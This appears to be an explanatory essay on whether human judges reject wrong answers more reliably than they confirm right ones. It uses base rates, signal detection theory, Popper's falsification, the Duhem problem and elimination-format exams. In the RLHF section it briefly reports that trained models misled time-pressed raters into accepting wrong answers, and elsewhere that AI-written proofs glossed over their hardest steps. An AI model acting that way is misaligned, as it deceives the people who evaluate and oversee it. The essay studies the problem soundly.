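# Are People More Reliable at Rejecting Wrong Answers Than at Confirming Right Ones?

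## What does it mean to be better at rejecting than at accepting?

People often have to judge answers they could not have produced themselves. A patient hears a diagnosis, or someone paid to rate chatbot replies gets a proof from a branch of mathematics they never studied. Either can accept the answer as right or reject it as wrong. The rejection may seem to deserve more trust, because one clear fault can show that an answer is wrong, but no single good feature can prove it right. Research on exams, memory, reasoning, expert panels and AI training bears on whether rejections are more reliable, but the claim is imprecise, and several quite different facts can make it look true.

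*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI systems 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. One was to find the Page time, a quantity in the quantum theory of black holes, for a setting with four spacetime dimensions. The problem builds on an earlier paper, one of whose co-authors needed about a day to solve it. Few other physicists would have known both the physics and the numerical technique. Two of the AI systems used formulas from that paper that hold in five dimensions, without adapting them to four. A physicist from a different specialty who noticed this mistake could reject the solution in a minute without knowing the right answer. To accept a solution, the same physicist would have to check the equations, the handling of the singular points and the numerical script, which comes close to solving the problem.

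The evidence so far favours rejection, but the same experiment also produced mistaken rejections. When the organisers first compared the answers of the strongest system, GPT-6 Astra, with the experts' own solutions, several answers looked wrong but later turned out to be right, because the experts had made subtle errors. Nobody could guess the answers to these problems, so a match between the AI's number and the expert's was strong evidence that both were right, whereas a mismatch showed only that at least one was wrong.

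Accepting an answer has its own problems when the judge lacks the expertise to check it. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) had 30 mathematicians referee AI-written proofs of research-level statements. The referees repeatedly found that the proofs treated routine parts in meticulous detail and glossed over the hardest steps. A reader who cannot follow the hardest steps sees mostly the careful parts and may accept the proof because of them.

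### Why the difference would matter

Developers use judgments like these to train AI systems through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the usual procedure, described in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), people compare pairs of responses or rate single ones, a separate "reward model" learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the language model to score highly with the reward model. If raters accept an error, the model can be rewarded for it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that raters under time pressure accepted more wrong answers from a model after this training than before. Rejecting a correct answer also does damage, because it trains the model away from something true.

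Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI on tasks they cannot judge unaided. Two examples are debate, in which a judge chooses between opposing arguments, and task decomposition, in which people judge small pieces of a problem that is too large for them. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) propose building on rejections instead. Their example is a cardiologist who can say that a patient's illness is not a heart disease without knowing what it is. They call this a complementary label, meaning a label that names a wrong answer.

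If a rater's "no" were more reliable than the same rater's "yes", developers could collect rejections from many people with narrow knowledge and treat approvals as provisional. Yin and colleagues assume that specialists can rule out wrong answers with high precision. Whether people in general can do so is an empirical question that mathematics can't settle.

### Four senses of "reliable"

Calling a judge reliable can mean that the judge's verdicts are correct. It can also mean that the judge gives the same verdict when shown the same answer again, that different judges give the same verdict, or that a judge's confidence matches their accuracy, so that about 80% of the verdicts given with 80% certainty are correct. A judge can easily be reliable in one of these senses but not in another.

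Repetition first. In the experiment behind *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants saw pairs of AI responses a second time after three days. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% where they had originally called one response much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better, so strength of preference carried some information about whether it would last. (There was no right answer here to be correct about.)

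Raters can also be individually consistent and still disagree with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people scored the similarity of two AI responses on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again in reversed order, no rater changed their score by more than one point. Yet agreement between raters about similarity of meaning reached only 0.33 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The contrast is real but somewhat exaggerated, because allowing a one-point change on a five-point scale is a lenient test of consistency.

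Agreement between raters does not establish that they are correct. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) notes that two AI judges may agree that a response is balanced when a specialist would say otherwise. Ten lay readers of medical advice may likewise agree and be wrong if they all lack the same piece of knowledge. Consistency does not establish correctness either. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative", and who will look very dependable on repeated items while measuring something other than what the developers intended.

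The claim that people are better at rejecting is a claim about correctness. Consistency and agreement are tempting substitutes because they are easier to measure when nobody has to know the right answer, but raters can be consistent or agree with each other and still be wrong. Confidence doesn't establish correctness either, since some of the raters Wen and colleagues studied accepted wrong answers with full confidence.

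### How the base rate can reverse the result

A judge who must accept or reject an answer can produce four outcomes:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is right** | correct acceptance | wrongful rejection |
| **Answer is wrong** | missed error | caught error |

The *catch rate* is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects. To measure it, researchers must know which answers are wrong, so they sometimes plant errors themselves. *EduPanel* (2026), a study of AI feedback on teaching videos, changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points and checked which changes the human experts caught.

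The catch rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects. Someone who has only the verdicts needs to know instead how likely a rejected answer is to be wrong. This is the *trustworthiness of a rejection*, the share of rejections that are correct. The trustworthiness of an acceptance is likewise the share of acceptances that are correct. Both depend on the judge and on the *base rate*, the share of all the judged answers that are wrong.

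Take a judge who is right 80% of the time on right answers and on wrong answers alike, and who therefore has no special talent for either verdict. Give this judge 100 answers, of which 75 are wrong. The judge rejects 60 of the 75 wrong answers and, by mistake, 5 of the 25 right ones. That makes 65 rejections, 60 of them correct. The judge accepts the other 20 right answers together with 15 wrong ones, so only 20 of 35 acceptances are correct. Changing nothing except the mix of answers gives the following:

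| Wrong answers in 100 | Rejections that are correct | Acceptances that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 60 of 65 (92%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| 50 | 40 of 50 (80%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| 25 | 20 of 35 (57%) | 60 of 65 (92%) |

A researcher who happened to work with the first mix would conclude that people are much better at rejecting, and one who worked with the last would conclude the opposite. They would be studying the same person. With *b* for the base rate, *k* for the catch rate and *H* for the share of right answers that the judge accepts, the general rule is:

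trustworthiness of a rejection = *bk* / [*bk* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *H*)]

Base rates in real use vary at least as widely as those in the table. On the physics problems of Chandra and colleagues, with web search allowed, the weakest system solved 21 of 50 and the strongest 49 of 50. If the 80% judge marked the weakest system's answers, about 85% of the rejections would be correct. On the strongest system's answers, only about one rejection in 13 would be correct, because there is one wrong answer to catch and 49 right ones to reject by mistake. The experts' answer key was far more accurate than an 80% judge, yet several of the first rejections of Astra's answers were mistaken and only one held up. So as AI systems improve on a given kind of task, a person's rejections become less trustworthy, even if the person's judgment stays the same.

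Questions with several options complicate this further, since most of the options are wrong by construction and guessing alone favours the eliminator.

### Skill and leaning

Judges also differ in whether they tend to accept or reject an answer when unsure. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate this tendency from skill. In this theory, each answer seems more or less plausible to the judge. Right answers seem more plausible on average, but some wrong answers seem more plausible than some right ones. The judge sets a cut-off for plausibility, accepts answers above it and rejects the rest.

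*Sensitivity*, written d' ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average impressions that right and wrong answers make, in units of their spread. *Response bias*, written c, is the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between the two averages. With *H* as before and *F* for the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts (1 minus the catch rate), Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

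d' = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

c = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.2) is −0.84. A d' of zero means that the judge cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. A positive c means that the judge leans towards rejecting, and a negative c means that the judge leans towards accepting. Some authors leave out the minus sign, which reverses the meaning of c. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) keeps it and applies the same measures to language models that must decide when to act. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses almost exactly this scheme, with *H* and *F* as the rates at which people accept correct and incorrect advice from an AI that disagrees with them.

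The 80% judge has a d' of 0.84 + 0.84, or about 1.7, and a c of zero. A stricter judge who accepts 63% of right answers and 9% of wrong ones has about the same d' but a c of about 0.5. The added strictness raises the share of wrong answers caught from 80% to 91%, but makes each rejection less trustworthy. Out of 100 right and 100 wrong answers, only 91 of the stricter judge's 128 rejections are correct (71%), compared with 63 of 72 acceptances (88%). A lenient judge of equal skill catches only 63% of wrong answers, but 88% of that judge's rejections are correct.

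In general, when half of the answers are wrong and the judge does better than chance, the verdict the judge gives less often is always more likely to be correct. "Better at rejecting" can therefore mean either catching more of the wrong answers or being right more often when rejecting. A judge who becomes more inclined to reject improves on the first measure but gets worse on the second.

Even the overall percentage of correct verdicts mixes skill with leaning, as Stanislaw and Todorov stress. On those 200 answers, the strict judge scores 77% and the unbiased judge 80%, although both are equally able to tell right from wrong. Stanislaw and Todorov give an example from medicine. In 1949 the president of the Radiological Society of North America reported that radiologists classified the same X-rays differently, and the disagreement seemed mysterious until researchers traced part of it to different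 leanings. Radiologists then learned to read all images with a lenient cut-off for calling something diseased, and to re-examine the positive ones with a strict cut-off.

The formulas cleanly separate skill from a leaning toward accepting or rejecting only if impressions of right and wrong answers both follow a normal curve with the same spread. Stanislaw and Todorov call the assumption of equal spread particularly suspect, and testing it requires graded confidence ratings rather than yes-or-no verdicts. There is reason to doubt it for answers to hard questions, because wrong answers range from absurd to nearly right, so impressions of them may well vary more than impressions of right answers.

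That scatter is one place where rejection could have a real advantage. The advantage can show up in the judge's surest verdicts, but not in a table of accepted and rejected answers, because the base rate, d' and c together account for every number in the table, and d' is a single figure for both verdicts. Suppose that 50 of 100 wrong answers contain a fault the judge can see, like the five-dimensional formula, and that the other 50 look exactly like the 100 right answers. The judge can then reject 50 answers with certainty, all correctly, but can't accept any with certainty. If the rater's form requires a verdict on every answer and the judge tosses a coin for the remaining 150, there will be 125 rejections, of which 75, or 60%, are correct. That is lower than the 67% for acceptances, and nobody reading the form could tell the 50 certain rejections from the rest.

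## Would rejecting be easier even for a judge with no bias?

A judge with no leaning towards yes or no can still find one verdict easier than the other, for two reasons unrelated to psychology. First, multiple-choice questions offer more wrong options than right ones, so rejecting any given option is more likely to be correct. This advantage is mostly an artefact of the question format. Second, some claims are so general that one counterexample disproves them, while no number of supporting examples proves them. This advantage is real, but it applies only to certain kinds of claim, and for others confirming is easier than rejecting.

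### Most options are wrong to begin with

Someone answering a four-option question in a language they cannot read will pick the right option 25% of the time. If they are asked to cross out a wrong option instead, they will succeed 75% of the time without knowing anything more, because whoever wrote the question set the base rate at three wrong options in four.

The usual correction for chance rests on a simple model. Suppose a judge knows what to do on a share *s* of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest, and that a blind guess succeeds with probability *g*. The judge's success rate is then *p* = *s* + (1 − *s*)*g*, and solving for *s* gives

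*s* = (*p* − *g*) / (1 − *g*)

On questions with four options, a judge who picks the right option 70% of the time does as well, after correcting for guessing, as one who crosses out a wrong option 90% of the time. The picker's corrected score is (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.60, and the eliminator's is (0.90 − 0.75)/0.25 = 0.60.

In exam scoring, the same correction is a penalty for wrong answers. *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification* (2026), a simulation of exams with five options per question, describes "formula scoring", which gives one point for a correct answer and deducts 1/(*n* − 1) points for a wrong one, where *n* is the number of options. With five options, the deduction is a quarter of a point. When the task is to cross out one of four options, a blind guesser crosses out three wrong options for every right one, so the same reasoning gives a penalty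 of three points for each right answer eliminated.

Equal corrected scores do not mean equal knowledge, though. Someone who knows the right answer to 60% of the questions, and nothing about the others, will pick correctly 70% of the time and eliminate correctly 90% of the time. Someone who can rule out only a single option on 60% of the questions, and knows nothing else, will also eliminate correctly 90% of the time but pick correctly only 30% of the time. So a person with a 90% elimination rate may know a great deal or very little. *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items* (2023) makes a related point about picking, which is that when examinees have partial knowledge, a correct answer depends partly on what they know and partly on luck.

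People favor some options over others when they guess, contrary to another of the model's assumptions. *Misclassification Produced by Rapid-Guessing Identification Methods and Their Suitability Under Various Conditions* (2026) describes a four-option test on which rapid guessers chose option B 30–40% of the time and option D only 10–20% of the time. They were right on 33% of the questions where B was correct and on 14% of those where D was. A habit of crossing out the last option would likewise move an eliminator's chance level away from 75%, by an amount that depends on where the test's author tends to put the right answers.

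A deeper problem is the assumption that people either know or guess. Perception researchers once used the same formula to correct for observers who report signals that aren't there. The National Academies' *Detection Sensitivity and Response Bias* recounts that the formula predicts a straight-line relation between correct and false reports as observers become more willing to say yes. Experiments produced a bowed curve instead, as signal detection theory predicts, and researchers replaced the know-or-guess model with d'.

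A judge with only one level of skill can score much higher at eliminating than at picking, even after correction for chance. Suppose that each of four options seems more or less plausible to the judge, with the same normal spread for right and wrong options, and that the judge picks the most plausible or crosses out the least plausible. A judge who picks correctly 70% of the time then has a d' of about 1.5. With the same d', that judge will cross out a wrong option about 97% of the time. Corrected for chance, the scores are 0.60 for picking and 0.88 for eliminating. A judge who eliminates correctly only 90% of the time also has a corrected score of 0.60, but a d' of about 0.75, half that of the 70% picker. A higher corrected score for elimination therefore doesn't by itself show a special talent for it.

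### How much information a verdict carries

A correct elimination also gives less information than a correct pick. Information theory measures the information in a statement by how improbable the statement was beforehand. A statement with probability *P* carries log₂(1/*P*) bits. If four options are equally likely, "the answer is C" has a probability of one in four and carries 2 bits, while "the answer is not B" has a probability of three in four and carries log₂(4/3), or about 0.42 bits. Further eliminations carry more because fewer options remain. The second carries 0.58 bits and the third 1 bit, so the three eliminations add up to the 2 bits carried by the right answer. With 100 equally likely options, the first elimination carries about 0.014 bits and the right answer 6.6.

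These figures assume the judge makes no mistakes. An elimination that is correct 90% of the time leaves a 10% chance on the crossed-out option and 30% on each of the others, which reduces the uncertainty from 2 bits to about 1.90. A pick that is correct 70% of the time, with its errors spread evenly, reduces it from 2 bits to about 1.36. The pick therefore removes roughly six times as much uncertainty as the elimination, although both get the same score after correcting for chance. Eliminations are easy to get right partly because they leave three of the four options open.

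The rarer verdict carries more information, so a "no" can be more informative than a "yes." If an AI system gets 49 of 50 problems right, learning for certain that a particular answer is wrong provides 5.6 bits of information, while learning that it is right provides 0.03.

### Why one counterexample is enough

Someone who picks option C rules out A, B and D, and so takes a bigger risk of being wrong than someone who rules out only B. The philosopher Karl Popper took a similar view of scientific laws in *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. He argued that the more a law prohibits, the more information it gives about the world, and the more chances there are to show that it is false.

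Popper's argument starts from the logical form of a law. "All swans are white" covers every swan, including those nobody has seen, so it implies that the next swan will be white. If the next swan is black, the law is false. This follows by *modus tollens*, the rule that if T implies O and O is false, then T is false. If the next swan is white, the law may still be false, because a false law can have true consequences. A thousand white swans would not prove it either. Popper also denied that they make the law even probable. Many philosophers reject that stronger claim, but the asymmetry between proof and refutation does not depend on it.

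By contrast, claims that something exists are easier to confirm than to reject. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* uses unicorns as an example. Not seeing a unicorn in one place does not show that there are none elsewhere, but seeing a single one would prove that they exist. In arithmetic, a judge who is given 89 can confirm that 8,633 has a factor other than 1 and itself by multiplying 89 by 97. To reject the same claim about 8,641, a judge using trial division must rule out all 24 primes below 93. Faster methods exist for large numbers, but they rely on theorems that cover all possible factors at once.

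Critics used this symmetry against Popper. Refuting "all swans are white" is the same act as confirming "there is a swan that is not white", so the choice of words seems arbitrary. Popper (1983), in *Realism and the Aim of Science*, agreed that the two acts are the same but denied that the choice is arbitrary. A universal claim is logically stronger than an existence claim because it has consequences for every individual swan. Scientists want universal claims because this strength lets them explain and predict things.

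This seems an adequate defence of Popper's account of science, but it still leaves the advantage dependent on the form of the answer, which someone judging other people's answers can't choose. Rejecting has the logical advantage when the answer is a general claim, but accepting has it when the answer is a claim that something exists.

The wording of an existence claim can change this. Popper's example is the claim that there is a chemical element with atomic number 72. If the claim stands alone, no number of failed searches can refute it. But when it is part of a theory that indicates how to find the element, a failed search counts against it. Chemists did find the element, hafnium, after Niels Bohr had predicted several of its properties. In everyday judging, too, "A study has shown this" is nearly impossible to refute, but once the author supplies a title, a journal and a year, a librarian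 may be able to refute it in minutes.

### When the test is at fault

So far the argument has assumed that the judge can be sure of the counterexample. The French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem pointed out that experiments in physics rarely test one hypothesis at a time. Gillies (1995), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, explains the difficulty with Newton's laws of motion and gravity, which by themselves imply nothing observable about the solar system. To predict a planet's path, astronomers have to add assumptions, for example about how many other planets there are. If the prediction fails, something in the whole collection is false, but logic does not identify the culprit. (Gillies exempts simpler laws. Kepler's claim that planets move in ellipses can fail against observed positions alone.)

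Two anomalies in astronomy that looked much alike show how hard it can be to tell which assumption is wrong when a prediction fails. When Uranus strayed from its calculated orbit, John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier kept Newton's theory and changed the assumption about the number of planets. They calculated where an unknown planet would have to be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune less than one degree from the predicted position. Mercury also departed from its calculated orbit, by about 41 arcseconds per century, and Leverrier again proposed an unseen planet, but nobody could find it. This time Newton's theory was wrong, and Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for the discrepancy in 1915.

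Even the observation in such a test depends on assumptions. Léon Foucault's experiment on the speed of light in water and in air seemed to decide between the particle and wave theories of light. But the apparatus showed a greenish spot to the right of a whitish one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended the problem from physics to all claims to knowledge, according to the encyclopedia's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, which is why philosophers often call it the Duhem-Quine problem.

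Popper never claimed that refutations were certain. A determined defender can always add an assumption, change a definition or accuse the observer of lying. Popper replied partly with a rule of conduct, proposing in *Falsifiability*, a later chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, that scientists accept a new auxiliary assumption only if it makes the theory easier to test. The assumption that Neptune existed meets this standard, since anyone with a good telescope could look for the planet. To prevent hasty rejection, he adds in the same chapter that scientists should treat a theory as refuted only when they have found an effect that others can reproduce, not after a few stray observations.

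In the later book, Popper argues that someone who knew for certain that every recorded observation was correct could refute a general law but still could not prove one, so doubt about observations does not cancel the asymmetry. To help identify which assumption is at fault when a prediction fails, he recommends varying the background assumptions from test to test, and designing tests in which two rival theories rely on the same ones. This reduces the risk of blaming the wrong hypothesis but does not remove it. Duhem thought that scientists ultimately have to rely on "good sense", and his position is closer to Popper's than their reputations suggest.

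A judge faces Duhem's problem whenever an answer conflicts with the judge's own beliefs, because the conflict alone doesn't show which is wrong. The experts who compared GPT-6 Astra's physics results with their own solutions faced this problem, and the errors were mostly theirs. Suppose that 2% of answers are wrong, and that a check flags all of these but also 5% of the right ones. Only 29% of the flagged answers are then wrong. A second, independent check with the same error rates raises this to 89% for answers that fail both, which is a good reason to follow Popper's advice to vary the background.

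Judges need very little background knowledge to spot some faults, such as a budget whose parts add up to 80 but whose total is given as 90. Internal contradictions like this are probably the safest grounds for rejection when judges don't know the subject well, although a contradiction alone does not show which of the conflicting statements is false.

### A bad argument can have a true conclusion

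A judge can find a real error and still reject the wrong thing. Suppose a pupil simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes and gets 1/4. The method is invalid, since it would also turn 13/34 into 1/4, but 16/64 does equal 1/4. A teacher would be right to mark the method wrong, but not the answer.

A judge who finds a false step in an argument should return to whatever confidence the conclusion deserved without the argument. How low that is depends on the question. If a long physics calculation gives a number that nobody could have guessed, and one step uses a formula for the wrong number of dimensions, the number is almost certainly wrong because so many other values were possible. But if the question was whether a statement is true or false, the answer could easily be right even though the argument for it is hopeless.

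A rating form with a single box for "wrong" mixes these cases together, so one bad argument can count against a true conclusion.

### What would settle the matter?

The table applies these distinctions to four kinds of answer that people often have to judge.

| Kind of answer | Enough for a decisive "wrong" | Enough for a decisive "right" |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | One invalid step, for the proof; a counterexample, for the theorem | A check of every step |
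| Program | One permitted input that gives a wrong output | A proof for all inputs, or a test of each one |
| Factual claim | One exception to a general claim; a complete search for an existence claim | A complete survey for a general claim; one instance for an existence claim |
| Forecast | The event fails to happen by the stated date | The event happens by that date |

A proof is in effect a general claim that every one of its steps follows. Suppose a proof has 20 steps, one of them false, and a reader can follow only five. If the false step is equally likely to be anywhere, the reader has a one-in-four chance of catching it, but would have no chance of establishing that a correct proof of the same length is correct. The real chance of catching the false step may well be lower, because mistakes are likely to sit in the hardest steps. The AI-written proofs in *First Proof Second Batch* tended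 to gloss over those steps. A glossed-over step is also harder to reject than a false one, since the missing reasoning may exist. However, mathematicians can establish a general claim for good, which Popper thought impossible for empirical laws. A computer program can now check each step of a suitably written proof, leaving the human judge mainly to decide whether the formal statement means what its author intended.

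Testing a program comes closer to Popper's picture. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, so a million passed tests cover almost none of them, while one failure shows that the program is wrong. But the judge has to recognise the failure. That is easy when a sorting program leaves a list out of order, and harder when a program calculates a quantity that nobody has calculated before, because its output may be wrong without looking wrong. "There is a bug" is also an existence claim, so a reviewer who finds a failing input can give it to a colleague, who can confirm the bug by running the program. A reviewer who finds no bug has no comparable evidence to share.

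Factual claims vary the most. A single platypus is enough to refute the general claim "no mammal lays eggs" and to confirm the existence claim "some mammal lays eggs." But many of the facts people look up concern a single event, such as the year two countries signed a treaty, and here neither verdict has much of a logical advantage. A reliable record will confirm the right year as readily as it rules out a wrong one. Without a record, a judge may still be able to reject a year in which one of the countries did not yet exist, but that takes some knowledge of history, and the judge could be mistaken about it.

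For forecasts, timing matters more than logical form. Popper's example of a testable statement is "It will rain here tomorrow". By the end of tomorrow, we will be able to confirm or refute it equally conclusively. A judge who has to rate it today can only assess the reasoning behind it, which may be bad even if it does rain. A forecast with no date, such as "there will be another stock market crash some day", can be confirmed by a crash but never refuted, however long we wait.

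Forecasts that give probabilities are even harder to judge, because a 70% chance of rain is consistent with both a wet day and a dry one. Only a long record can count for or against them. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance on 100 days and it rains on only 40, the total is more than six standard deviations below what the forecasts imply (treating the days as independent), and it would be unreasonable to keep trusting them. If it rains on 70 of the 100 days, the record looks perfect, but someone who knew only that it rains there on 70% of days could have produced the same record by forecasting 70% every day.

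## What do exams show when students cross out wrong options?

Exams are a good place to test whether people are better at rejecting wrong answers than confirming right ones, because examiners can check every rejection against the answer key. In 1953 the American psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed that students cross out the options they believe are wrong instead of marking the one they believe is right, a format that became known as elimination testing. Most researchers who have studied it wanted to make marking fairer, so their results provide only indirect evidence on the comparison between rejecting and confirming.

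### What an answer pattern can reveal

In *Negatively Marked Elimination-Format Multiple-Choice Questions Are Associated with High Cognitive Load*, Newton, Furby and colleagues (2025) asked people which organ is primarily responsible for producing insulin. The options were blood, bowel, stomach, pancreas and liver. In an ordinary exam, a student who has narrowed these down to pancreas and liver has to guess, and if they guess liver, they get the same mark as someone who has never heard of insulin. In an elimination test, the student can cross out blood, bowel and stomach and stop there, which shows partial knowledge.

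*Negatively-Marked MCQ Assessments That Reward Partial Knowledge Do Not Introduce Gender Bias* (Bond, Bodger and colleagues, 2013) classifies students' responses by which options they cross out. A student who crosses out all four wrong options shows full knowledge, and one who crosses out only some of them shows partial knowledge. Crossing out the right answer along with some wrong options counts as partial misinformation, and crossing out only the right answer counts as full misinformation. Students who cross out nothing or everything show no knowledge.

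On a five-option question about which organ makes insulin, a student who knows nothing and guesses will pick the pancreas one time in five on average, but a student convinced that it can't be the pancreas never will. Frary (1980), in *The effect of misinformation, partial information, and guessing*, compared six scoring methods and found that misinformed students always had lower expected scores than completely ignorant ones. An ordinary wrong answer doesn't show whether the student was misinformed or ignorant.

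Even the options a student crosses out are only indirect evidence of what the student believes. A student who crosses out every option except "pancreas" may have known the answer, or may have hesitated between two options and guessed.

### Two ways to score an elimination

Under the traditional rule, a student earns 1/(*n* − 1) marks for each wrong option crossed out, where *n* is the number of options, and loses a full mark for crossing out the right one. With five options, each correct elimination earns a quarter of a mark. The student who hesitates between pancreas and liver, and crosses out the other three, gets 3/4 of a mark. If the same student guessed between the two in an exam with formula scoring, where a wrong answer loses a quarter of a mark, they would average 3/8.

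Vanderoost, Janssen and colleagues (2018), in *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments*, used a rule that removes this bonus. Arnold and Arnold had devised it earlier. A student who crosses out *x* wrong options and keeps the right one scores

*x* / [(*n* − *x*)(*n* − 1)]

and a student who crosses out the right option loses 1/(*n* − 1), whatever else they cross out. With five options and three correct eliminations, the score is 3/(2 × 4) = 3/8. Guessing between the two remaining options would give, on average, ½ × 1 + ½ × (−¼), which is also 3/8.

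The match is not a coincidence of these numbers. After *x* correct eliminations, *n* − *x* options remain, and a guess among them is right with probability 1/(*n* − *x*). The expected score from guessing is therefore

1/(*n* − *x*) − [(*n* − *x* − 1)/(*n* − *x*)] × 1/(*n* − 1) = *x* / [(*n* − *x*)(*n* − 1)]

| Options crossed out, of five | Traditional rule | Arnold and Arnold's rule |
|---|---|---|
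| All four wrong ones | 1 | 1 |
| Three wrong ones | 3/4 | 3/8 |
| Two wrong ones | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| One wrong one | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| The right one and three wrong ones | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| The right one only | −1 | −1/4 |

The scoring rule also affects how sure a student should be before rejecting an option. Suppose a student has crossed out three wrong options and thinks the answer is 70% likely to be pancreas and 30% likely to be liver. Under the traditional rule, crossing out liver would gain a quarter of a mark with 70% probability and lose a full mark with 30% probability. This lowers the expected score, and crossing out liver would raise it only if the chance that liver is right were below 20%. Under Arnold and Arnold's rule, crossing out liver raises the expected score from 0.375 to 0.625, and a student who thinks either of the last two options is even slightly more likely should eliminate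 the other.

So a student who wants the best expected mark should be more than 80% sure before making the last elimination under the traditional rule, but only slightly more than 50% sure under the other. Because the cut-off is higher under the traditional rule, students with the same knowledge will make a larger share of correct eliminations under it.

Without a real penalty for crossing out the right answer, elimination scoring rewards guessing more than an ordinary exam does. *More "Oust The Incorrect"* discusses a rule that gives one point for each wrong option crossed out, and zero for the question if the student crosses out the right one. A student who knows nothing and crosses out two or three of five options at random averages 1.2 points out of 4, or 30%, compared with 20% for picking one answer at random in an ordinary exam.

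### Higher marks from the same knowledge

Bond and colleagues had the same students answer the same 25 questions twice, once by picking the right option and once by eliminating wrong ones, with penalties for mistakes in each. They collected 176 pairs of answer sheets from life science students at Swansea University. The 136 first-year students averaged 44.0% when they picked and 48.3% when they eliminated, under the traditional rule. The 40 second-year students averaged 34.6% and 38.0%. The test was voluntary, and students admitted that they had not revised properly, so many of them probably half-remembered a good deal of the material.

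These gains could come entirely from the scoring. Each time a student correctly narrows a question to two options and stops, instead of guessing between them, the traditional rule gives an extra 3/8 of a mark on average. If the first-years did this on 11 or 12% of the questions, their average would rise by the observed 4.3 percentage points without any improvement in their judgment. That frequency is plausible, since the medical students whom Vanderoost and colleagues studied kept exactly two options on 5.6 to 12.8% of questions, depending on the exam.

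That study covered 683 students at KU Leuven in Belgium taking real exams in Paediatrics and Gynaecology. One year group eliminated options in Paediatrics and picked single answers in Gynaecology, and the other did the reverse. Wrong picks carried the usual quarter-mark penalty, and the scoring of eliminations followed Arnold and Arnold's rule. After adjusting for students' general grades, gender and exam date, the researchers found no significant difference in marks between the formats.

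Otoyo and Bush (2018), in *Addressing the Shortcomings of Traditional Multiple-Choice Tests*, got a similar result from a more direct comparison. Computing students at London South Bank University answered each four-option question twice, once by picking a single option and once by marking every option they thought might be right. If a student marked *k* options and the right one was among them, the score was 1/*k*, which is what a guess among those options would earn on average. Across 200 tests in three rounds, the average marks out of 20 were 10.85, 10.62 and 10.52 for single picks, and 10.50, 10.26 and 10.52 when students could mark several options. Students marked the options they wanted to keep, not those they wanted to exclude, which may change how they behave. Still, the result is fairly strong evidence that a chance to express doubt doesn't raise marks once the scoring bonus is removed.

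Single picks scored higher in 101 of the 200 tests and lower in 52. Otoyo and Bush suggest that some students marked a second option to be safe when their first choice was right. If so, students who said they couldn't decide between two options often had grounds to reject one of them, and could have done better than a coin toss.

Results also vary with the subject. *A comparative study of measures of partial knowledge in multiple-choice tests* (Ben-Simon, Budescu and Nevo, 1997) compared seven testing methods in four content areas and found none that was consistently best. The examinees were applicants to Israeli universities, with a different group using each method. According to Bond and colleagues, elimination produced higher scores than penalised picking in general knowledge and mathematical reasoning, the same scores in figural reasoning and lower scores in general reasoning. If people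 were generally better at rejecting wrong answers, the pattern should have been more uniform.

Ben-Simon and colleagues also found that more able examinees were, on average, better judges of how much they knew, and so could benefit more from methods that reward partial knowledge. Elimination may therefore not mainly help people who know little about a subject, because using the format well requires knowing which of their doubts to trust.

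### Knowledge that a single pick hides

Students express doubt when an exam lets them. In the Leuven exams, between 95.5% and 98.4% of students kept more than one option on at least one question, where an ordinary exam would have made them guess or leave the question blank. On average, they kept more than one option on 14.7% to 18.7% of questions. The share of questions left blank was about five percentage points lower than when students could pick only one option.

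When the Leuven students had to pick single answers in Gynaecology, women at the first sitting left an average of 8.4 of the 80 questions blank and men 6.6, although women did better in the course. This difference almost disappeared among the students who eliminated options. Those students were in a different year group, but the comparison suggests that single picks partly reflect how willing students are to risk a guess.

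It is harder to show that the extra crossings-out reflect real knowledge. The best evidence comes from statistical models that estimate each student's ability from all of their answers. *Modeling partial knowledge on multiple-choice items using elimination testing* (2019) applies such a model to an engineering exam and argues that eliminations allow more accurate estimates of ability than single answers do. If students crossed out options at random when in doubt, their partial answers would add nothing to the estimate. Bradbard (1986), in *Use of the Coombs elimination procedure in classroom tests*, found that elimination reduced guessing among 29 statistics students and made their marks modestly more consistent.

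Consistency is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a student who cautiously keeps two options on many questions is also consistent. *Measures of partial knowledge and unexpected responses in multiple-choice tests* (2007) concluded that elimination scoring and conventional scoring don't measure the same knowledge. This is probably because elimination scoring captures both partial knowledge and caution.

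### How often do students cross out the right option?

Ideally, we would compare how many of the options students crossed out were right with how many wrong options the same students chose when they had to pick one. Researchers have rarely made this comparison, but their published averages put limits on the result.

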